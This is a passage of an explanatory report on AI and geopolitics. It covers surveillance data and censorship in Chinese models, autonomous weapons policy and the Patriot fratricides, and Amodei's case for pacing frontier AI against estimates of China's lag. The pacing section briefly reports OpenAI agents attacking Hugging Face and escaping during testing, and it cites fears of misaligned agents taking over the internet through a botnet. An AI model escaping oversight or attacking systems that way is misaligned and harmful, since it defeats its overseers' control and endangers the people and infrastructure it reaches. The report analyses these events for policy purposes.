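Both studies also compare Chinese companies with other Chinese companies under the same political system, so neither can show that a dictatorship innovates faster than a democracy would. They show that government contracts and data help contractors, and democracies supply both. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman give the example of Amazon's contract with Britain's National Health Service. Amazon needed access to non-public medical data and could use it to develop commercial products.

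### From facial recognition to general-purpose models

Facial recognition benefits from surveillance data about as much as any AI application could, because the software must match the same face across different angles and cameras. Street cameras record those images, and private companies have no close substitute. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text and computer code, and street video would teach it little about either. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman expect their result to extend to fields where governments hold most of the data, such as maps and health, but an advantage in those fields would be much narrower than one in AI as a whole.

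Police contracts also do not appear to be a good route to frontier AI. If they were, the main police contractors should have had a head start. The facial-recognition companies in the two studies include Yitu, Hikvision and Megvii, but China's best-known general-purpose models come from other companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Surveillance spending may have helped indirectly, because engineers and methods can move between companies, but nobody has measured that.

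Surveillance data might matter more for robots and drones, which have to interpret video of streets and crowds. Chinese developers of language models are more obviously short of compute than of data, and police video cannot make up for a lack of chips.

### State money and direction

An authoritarian government can also direct money, electricity and researchers towards AI without winning a budget vote. Zhang's main example in The Strategist is the UAE. A state-funded institute there built Falcon, an open language model that matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures in 2023. The sovereign wealth fund backs G42, the country's leading AI company, and the national security adviser chairs the company. The state has founded a university devoted to AI, and developers also benefit from cheap electricity and rules that let companies train models on anonymised hospital records.

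The UAE's success depended heavily on foreign technology. According to Zhang, it could buy advanced chips freely, unlike China. G42 also signed a $100 million supercomputer deal with the American company Cerebras. If Anthropic is right about who is at the frontier, Falcon did not give the UAE a lasting place there. State money can produce one good model quickly, but keeping up requires repeated investment, skilled people and a supply of chips.

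Zhang concludes that a democracy cannot replicate the UAE's approach. That is true of its political control, but less so of its spending. Beraja and colleagues cite American military research, which led to the internet, and France's state-led nuclear programme. But a government that gives data or money to favoured companies may discourage new ones from entering the market.

### Does censorship make models worse?

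Censorship could add work for developers, who have to filter training data, teach the model to avoid forbidden answers and test it for political mistakes before launch. It may also make the model less useful on subjects such as history or corruption. Recent tests give good evidence that Chinese models censor, but they do not measure how much censorship reduces their abilities.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, given in Chinese and English, that all six Chinese models failed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, and R1's written reasoning repeated Communist Party positions. DeepSeek Chat, an earlier model, scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese. The researchers infer that advanced reasoning comes with more thorough censorship, but one pair of models and ten questions cannot establish a trend. The comparison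 also gives some reason to doubt that censorship will hold China back, since the more heavily censored model was the one built for advanced reasoning.

Censorship can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests how readily models help with information operations, which are organised attempts to influence public opinion. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

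Counting refusals as a sign of safety would overrate DeepSeek's model, because some of its refusals protect the Party from criticism without protecting the public from propaganda. The researchers attribute part of the pattern to censorship by the provider rather than refusal by the model itself. A filter outside the model could block an answer without damaging what the model has learned.

The effect is smaller on less obviously forbidden subjects. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience* (2026) compares how acceptable DeepSeek and four Western-trained models rated conduct in morally ambiguous situations. In Mandarin scenarios involving institutions, DeepSeek gave lower ratings. The difference was statistically clear but modest in practice, with an effect size of 0.158 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of ratings do not overlap.

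None of these tests covers mathematics, programming or scientific research. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without political restrictions and comparing the results. Without that comparison, the best evidence is that heavily censored Chinese models have stayed within months of the leading American ones, so the restrictions are unlikely to severely weaken a model's abilities.

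### Political risk and lost talent

Entrepreneurs have less reason to build a large company if the ruler can take it from them. Beraja and colleagues cite Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. They say the authorities detained him for months after he angered the Communist Party. Some founders may respond by keeping their companies small or starting them abroad. Nobody can count the companies that people were too afraid to start, so the total effect is unknown.

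Alibaba still went on to produce the Qwen models, which suggests that political risk can frighten founders without stopping an established company's research. The economists also suggest that a ruler who depends on AI for political control has a reason to protect the companies that supply it. A company whose products helped citizens organise or avoid surveillance could rely less on that protection.

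Many Chinese-born AI researchers work in the United States, and some may have left China to escape political control. But the United States also offers high pay, strong universities and better access to chips, so the number of emigrants does not show how much talent China loses because of authoritarian rule. China also trains enough researchers that it can lose many and still have a large number left.

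### Rulers misled by their own data

AI may also damage rulers' judgement. In *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that it can reinforce a dictator's false beliefs. All governments use biased data, but in a democracy people harmed by a biased system can protest, sue or vote, which exposes some errors. In a dictatorship, people hide their opinions and officials have reason to hide failures.

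The error can then build on itself:

1. Citizens and officials report what they think is safe to say.
2. An AI system trained on those reports predicts that a bad policy is popular or successful.
3. The ruler trusts the prediction and continues the policy.
4. Critics become more cautious, which makes the next round of data worse.

The economics paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models how repression can lead to serious mistakes, even without AI. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes the consequences worse if the dictator later loses power. The dictator therefore values loyalty more and competence less when choosing subordinates, which makes such mistakes more likely. Mao's Great Leap Forward is one of the paper's examples. An AI adviser could make the problem worse if it learned from the reports of loyal but incompetent officials.

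Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams* that advanced AI could instead help autocrats process information and make decisions, which has traditionally been one of their weaknesses. Some data is harder to falsify than an opinion survey. For example, a camera can record who attended a protest even if everyone there would lie about it, and the results in *AI-tocracy* suggest that such information helps to suppress unrest. But rulers can't learn from camera footage whether citizens would support a war or whether the army could win it.

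Farrell and colleagues' theory is plausible for questions of that sort, but there is little direct evidence that AI has made dictators' decisions worse. The weakness would also affect governing more than building AI, because engineers can train an excellent model for a badly informed ruler. It should not reassure democracies, since a deluded ruler with strong AI may be more likely to start a war.

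### Adoption may matter more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain the most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers when many industries adopt them, which can take decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States spread new machinery more widely and became the stronger economy. Ding particularly emphasizes training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt a technology for use in factories and offices.

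In a 2023 article, Ding applied this argument to China. He found that it ranked much lower internationally for adopting technology than for innovation. The Soviet Union had a similar weakness after the Second World War, when its impressive research spread poorly through the economy. On this view, judging China by its breakthroughs overstates how much power it will gain from them.

In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, by contrast, China adopts AI faster. This is worth taking seriously because Beijing's AI+ Initiative aims at adoption, and a 2022 Ipsos survey reported by The Strategist ranked China and Saudi Arabia as the most optimistic countries about AI. Hwang also expects democracies to face more friction in deploying AI because they need public consent.

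A government can order every office to install an AI system, but that may not make the staff more productive. Facial recognition spread quickly in China partly because the police were willing to buy it. A textile factory, by contrast, has to earn back what it spends on AI, and it may have no one who can adapt the software to its machines.

Ding's figures for China predate the recent wave of cheap generative models, so they cannot show how quickly Chinese businesses adopted AI in 2025 and 2026. Many adoption figures for those years do not measure this either. Some count people who have tried a chatbot, and others count companies that use AI for any purpose. A country could score highly on both measures with little change in how its industries work. Productivity across many industries would be a better test of Ding's argument, but productivity gains may take years to appear.

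### Why comparing China with the United States proves little

Comparing China with the United States cannot show whether authoritarian rule helps or hinders AI development, because the two countries differ in much more than their political systems. China has about four times as many people, while the United States is much richer per person and controls access to the best AI chips. If Chinese models trail American ones, the cause could be censorship or a shortage of chips, and if they nearly catch up, it could be state direction, a large supply of engineers or distillation.

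Studies of many countries can control for some differences between countries, but their results conflict. Von Knebel reviews one study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies were generally less innovative, and two others that found no such link. Another study he cites found that income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic. These results concern whole economies over long periods, so they may not apply to frontier AI, which depends on a few laboratories and enormous computing budgets.

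Other authoritarian states with similar politics have had very different results. The UAE became known for a language model, while Russia, according to Beraja and colleagues, is a leading producer of facial-recognition technology and has used it for political control.

Following one country over time would keep size and culture more constant than comparing different countries. In China, however, the effect of political control would still be hard to isolate, because control tightened in the same years that AI investment soared and the United States began restricting chip sales.

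## Do armed forces gain an edge by dropping limits on military AI?

An army that lets machines select and attack targets can act faster than one that waits for a person to decide, but this matters only in some kinds of fighting. The gain is clearest when missiles are incoming and there is almost no time to deliberate, or when jamming cuts the radio link to a drone. In most other strikes, the human decision takes up only a small part of the total time. The United States also allows its forces more autonomy than people who argue against restraint assume.

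The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Soldiers often say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person's approval to strike, and "on the loop" if a person only supervises and can step in.

### What the United States allows

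The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that nobody has formally defined this phrase. US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

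The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Its 2012 predecessor did not require a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Anyone at the Pentagon who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version for letting officials waive the review and for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones.

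In April 2026 the Pentagon moved further towards autonomous systems when it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the new text describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The doctrine says American forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

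In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. No new version had appeared by late September (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). The command is still only a proposal, with a target date of October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). An internal memo has since set nearer deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

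Companies may constrain a democracy's army more than the army's own directives do. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A Chinese supplier would find it much harder to publicly refuse China's army.

### Who opposes a treaty?

Democracies and dictatorships were on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or said they were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian.

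The Guardian's coverage is inconsistent about where France and Germany stand on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes the earlier coverage, lists both among 50 states that asked in October for a mandate to negotiate. Antena 3 lists both among the states opposing binding law a month later, along with Britain, Japan and South Korea.

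Russia resisted hardest. Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, writes that on the final night Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3.30 in the morning, the text instead called for states to "elaborate" an instrument, and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The talks will run until 2028 without any commitment to binding limits.

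Løvold also blames Washington, although diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation had sought a compromise. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that in September the two governments had already forced the removal of a UN draft's requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

China is open to a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the treaty would restrict it little if it used China's own definition. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, China defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to qualify. A drone that chose its own targets but obeyed an order to return would remain legal, and few commanders would want a weapon they could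 not stop. In 2018 China also said it wanted to ban the use of such weapons, but not their development.

Political declarations on military AI, which have no legal force, show a similar mix. Nearly 60 countries endorsed the declaration on responsible military use that the United States launched in 2023, but China and Russia did not. China signed a more general call to action in The Hague that year, but did not endorse the plan that 61 countries backed in Seoul in 2024. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new declaration, while the United States and China declined.

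Russia and the United States have accepted almost no outside limits on autonomous weapons. China has expressed more support for limits, but it has published no equivalent of the US Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know what review a Chinese weapon has to pass.

### When does the human decision slow an attack?

The time an attack takes has three parts:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{strike}}$$

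Suppose an army is hunting a howitzer 10 kilometres away. A reconnaissance drone and its analysts need eight minutes to find and identify the gun, and an officer needs two minutes to approve the strike. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour then takes six minutes to arrive. The attack takes 16 minutes in total, and removing the officer's approval would save two of them.

Better software for spotting guns would save more time than removing the officer. If it cut detection to one minute, the attack would take nine minutes with the officer still in place. The officer's two minutes would then be 22% of the total, up from 12.5%. This helps explain why armies feel more pressure to remove the human decision as they automate the other steps.

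Officers reported that in the US Army's 2020 Project Convergence exercise, the time from detecting a target to firing at it fell from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. Most of the saving came from passing data automatically and matching each target to a weapon, while a soldier still approved the shot. The Army is not a neutral judge of its own exercise, but the result shows that an army can save a lot of time without removing people from the decision to fire.

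The human decision is a bottleneck in three situations. First, a rocket fired from a few kilometres away lands in well under a minute, so a two-minute approval would come too late, and defensive guns and interceptors need to fire automatically. Second, jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, so that no decision reaches it. Third, a large number of targets can create a queue. If 100 drones each find a target at once and one officer spends two minutes on each, the last drone waits more than three hours.

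An army can shorten the queue for human approval by adding officers, which is easier than shortening flight times. Antena 3 reports that American forces, helped by AI targeting systems, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. That is a little over 40 an hour, which two officers could approve at two minutes each. The larger problem is that two minutes may not be enough to notice a mistake. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes a US Army corps that aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with a targeting cell of about 20 people. If they shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, a person would still approve each decision but might not have time to check it.

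### What autonomous guidance has changed in Ukraine

The best combat evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns guidance rather than the choice of targets. Pilots fly small explosive drones over a video link, which jamming or terrain can break, often just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows the target's image for the rest of the flight.

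Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so Ukrainian units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree, because if each drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit. That gives five to ten drones at the old rates and fewer than two at the new ones.

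Bondar's figures come from people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, and nobody has published a controlled trial. The best drones may go to the best pilots, and manufacturers have a reason to report good results. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, which means 20–40% reached them. From that baseline, terminal guidance would roughly double or triple the success rate, whereas Bondar's figures imply about a fivefold increase. Even the smaller gain would matter greatly to an army short of drones and pilots.

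Ukraine could make this gain while people still chose the targets. In Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final groups of targets, while software kept the drones on course after they lost their signal (Just Security). Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which prevents radio jamming and keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight.

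Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a drone it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U can find, select and attack targets without an operator, which would make it fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. No independent figures show that it hits more of the right targets than a piloted drone does. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators but think people will still decide whether to strike, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

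Opponents also adapt. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how US Marines tested a system trained to detect people. Some crept up on it under a cardboard box, others somersaulted, and one hid behind a small fir tree. The system detected none of them, though a soldier watching the same camera would have noticed a box moving across a field.

### How Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen

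The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can fire automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first case, the loss of a Tornado jet on 23 March, found a chain of failures:

1. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly probably failed, so the battery got no reply to its signal.
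2. The Patriot's software classified the descending jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad.
3. The battery lacked its normal communications with other units, which might have corrected the mistake.
4. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both men in the Tornado died.

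A person made the decision, but the crew's information came from the system that had made the error. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. It also found that the crew's training had covered how to recognise generic threats but not how to spot false alarms.

Trust broke down within days. An American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked onto him, fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery. Commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that on 2 April a false missile track appeared on a Patriot screen, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Its missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

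The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even one error per million chances would put several aircraft at risk. A peacetime test with a few hundred flights would probably miss a flaw that rare.

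None of this justifies switching the automation off. Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi missiles in that war, and a slow manual procedure could have let some of them through. People make deadly mistakes unaided too, and even a soldier's argument for human judgment is titled *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). But a flaw in shared software can affect every unit that uses it, while one soldier's confusion does not affect the whole army.

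### Escalation between machines

Autonomous weapons could also widen a conflict that neither government wants. One side's drone might treat an approaching patrol as an attack and fire. The other side's defences would return fire, and both governments might learn of the clash only after people had died. A human crew can hesitate or recognise a warning shot, which gives leaders time to call each other.

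Evidence for this comes mostly from simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame about a future crisis in Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how likely such escalation is, and its players knew that nobody would die. But it does show that a reaction can save a ship and still be politically disastrous.

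### What Chinese military writers worry about

Some Chinese military writers accept the speed argument. Elsa Kania describes their expectation that combat will eventually become too fast for human minds to follow in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). But many of their colleagues doubt that AI is ready. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University examined 59 articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics from 2017 to 2022. These writers complained of poor data, vulnerable sensors and networks, and inadequate testing. They also worried that an enemy could deceive AI systems whose reasoning commanders could not check.

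The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is short of data partly because China last fought a major war in 1979. It can generate data in exercises, but an exercise will not contain every trick that a real enemy would try. In July 2025, a commentary in the PLA's newspaper warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. Such writers do not set policy, and some may stress weaknesses to win funding, but their warnings make it hard to argue that only democracies worry about unreliable weapons.

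Centralised command gives the PLA a reason to adopt AI that advises headquarters and a reason to limit autonomous weapons. Political officers share authority with commanders, and the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army. A weapon that operates autonomously after losing contact with headquarters takes power away from these officers and the Party. AI that advises headquarters strengthens central control by letting senior officers supervise more units directly. The PLA has also criticised some of its commanders under the slogan "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make a decision. This lack of faith in its officers might lead the PLA to rely too readily on AI advice, while hesitating to give weapons at the front real independence.

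### Which limits cost combat power?

Requiring a person to approve every shot would seriously weaken missile defence and could lead to the loss of the ship or base under attack. Banning all guidance that works without a radio link would have prevented a large share of Ukraine's hits. Current American policy includes neither limit, so a rival would gain little advantage over the United States by rejecting them.

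Requiring human approval is much less of a disadvantage in planned strikes, attacks on fixed targets and decisions that could start a war. It is almost no disadvantage with nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have both said should remain under human control. In these decisions, a few minutes of delay give people a chance to catch an error that could not be undone later.

Realistic testing, independent ways to identify friendly forces, and training in how the software fails all take time and money before a war, but they make a weapon more useful once fighting starts. Limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may act also make it more useful. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has hunted enemy radars without further human decisions after launch, a task narrow enough for commanders to predict most of what it will do. An army that skipped these precautions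 could field its weapons sooner. But it would risk repeating what happened with the Patriot in 2003, when commanders stopped trusting a fast weapon and restricted its use in the middle of a war.

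## How much of its lead would a democracy lose by slowing down?

Pacing could directly reduce a country's lead because it would slow the development of AI itself, whereas limits on weapons restrict what an army may do with AI. The best-known proposal for pacing comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also offers a rule for how much a democracy can safely slow down.

### Amodei's rule

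In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

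Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are good subjects for that research. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Companies in democracies then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

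As Bauschard (2026) summarises the rule in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down before that last step succeeds only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily. He therefore also wants to widen the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation.

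If China keeps going at full speed, the United States can delay any given AI ability by no more than its lead without China reaching it first. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at best, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in the Russian magazine Profile. American restraint alone could provide a year only at the top of his range, and it could not provide two. The rest of the time he wants would have to come from a larger lead or a slower China.

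President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Whether slowing down would let China overtake the United States depends on the size of the American lead, how much a given policy slows American companies, and whether Chinese companies slow down too.

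### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a second part, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already slowed down. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy it.

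According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safeguards are not good enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making the next one more capable, but it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend that period. He also proposes requiring outside audits, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments before training, internal use, and release. Under his proposals, regulators could block a model whose safeguards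 did not match its abilities.

The legal wait would delay a company by less than its full length. A company that made two big advances a year would spend 120 to 180 days of that year waiting, but its researchers could keep working with the previous model. They would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. That loss is small while AI helps researchers only modestly, and it grows as AI takes over more of their work.

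When one company slows down, the country also loses less ground than the company does. The American lead is the lead of whichever American laboratory is ahead, so if Anthropic slows down while OpenAI or Google continues at full speed, Anthropic mostly loses ground to its American rivals. The national lead shrinks only when all the leading companies slow down together. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this pacing, which it defines as delaying AI above a chosen level of ability throughout a jurisdiction.

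Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The commentator still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its November share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing new products on schedule, including two models on 9 November.

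Anthropic made a better-documented sacrifice when it held back its model Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He meant the lead over other American companies, since their models were the ones close enough to catch up.

Independent evaluators could settle such doubts, but so far their access is limited. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He supports pacing and thinks Amodei underestimates how much slowing the American lead allows.

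### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies have taken about seven months on average to release a model as good as the best American one, according to a December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Most other estimates are close to that.

Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, ChinaTalk adds its writer's own estimate of two months, which would bring the lead to about nine months. Outsiders can't know what a company is holding back, and a secret Chinese model would make the estimated lead smaller.

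The gap can also be much smaller in a particular skill than it is on average. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. A small gap there is concerning because agentic coding also helps with building better AI and breaking into computers. A country could be seven months behind overall but almost level in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

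The lag between open-weight and closed models doesn't measure the gap between the United States and China, because American companies publish some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed.

Bauschard objects that "the lead" means little until someone says what the leader can do to the other side with it. Similarly, the harm from slowing down depends on which capabilities are delayed. A six-month delay in better customer-service chatbots would cost the United States some revenue, while the same delay in software that finds and repairs security flaws could leave its power grid exposed to attack.

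### Nine to one, or sixteen to one?

The American advantage in compute is larger than the advantage in models, though the estimates measure different things. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only the leading laboratories and finds that the American ones have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. When Parrack compares one leading American laboratory with one Chinese counterpart, the ratio is only about 3.5 to 1.

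The last two ratios are hard to reconcile. For both to be right, the United States would need four or five times as many such laboratories as China, since 16 is about 4.6 times 3.5. It doesn't have that many, so the two organisations probably count chips or laboratories differently.

For research speed, the comparison between single laboratories matters most, because rival companies do not pool their chips. Parrack estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. The gain is smaller than the ratio because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures fit a simple rule, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute:

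$$\frac{v_{US}}{v_{China}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C_{US}}{C_{China}}} = \sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9$$

Here *v* is the speed of research and *C* is compute. Under this rule, a laboratory that halved its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed. An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own chips and use the rest for safety work or customers.

Parrack concludes that the United States can pace without losing its real advantage, which is its compute rather than the few months by which its models are ahead. That compute would take years to match. Pacing, as he uses the term, limits the compute that companies use for research but lets them keep deploying AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units and also uses half a unit for research. The United States would then have 8.5 units left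 to run AI for its businesses and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the United States would still have 14 times as much left as China.

Parrack also argues that pacing might not cause any delay. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release, which a steadier company might have avoided. This is possible, but one company's delays in one year are weak evidence that careful development is as fast as hurried development.

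Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and calls his analysis preliminary. The estimate of 1.9 also assumes equally good models, but American models are currently better. Neither his theory nor Anthropic's can explain through compute alone why the American lead is so small.

### How following helps the follower

ChinaTalk says Chinese developers benefit from "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind another to reduce wind resistance. Distillation is the best-known form, but a follower also learns which research ideas work without having to run the failed experiments itself. It can buy older training data and practice tasks at a fraction of their original price. It can also learn methods from published work, departing employees and gossip, or steal them.

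IFP has tried to put a number on distillation:

1. The leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how abilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments suggests that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months.

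The result is close to Epoch's seven months, and IFP's method could have produced a different figure. But the evidence behind step 3 is scarce, and ChinaTalk says other estimates vary a good deal. If unreleased American models make the true lead nine months, the two methods agree less closely. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it.

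Chinese companies might instead be keeping up through more efficient methods. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that there is no particular reason to expect a lab short of compute to discover better software sooner. Labs with more chips can run more experiments, and they can adopt a Chinese discovery as soon as someone publishes it.

If drafting matters this much, a slower leader would also slow its followers. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold each model for an extra six months before release. Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for about six months, so the gap might hardly change. But holding back a release does not slow research inside the company, and ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. The delay would give testers more time before the public gets a model, but it would do little about an agent that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's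 agents did in July.

American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the data distillers obtain by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences.

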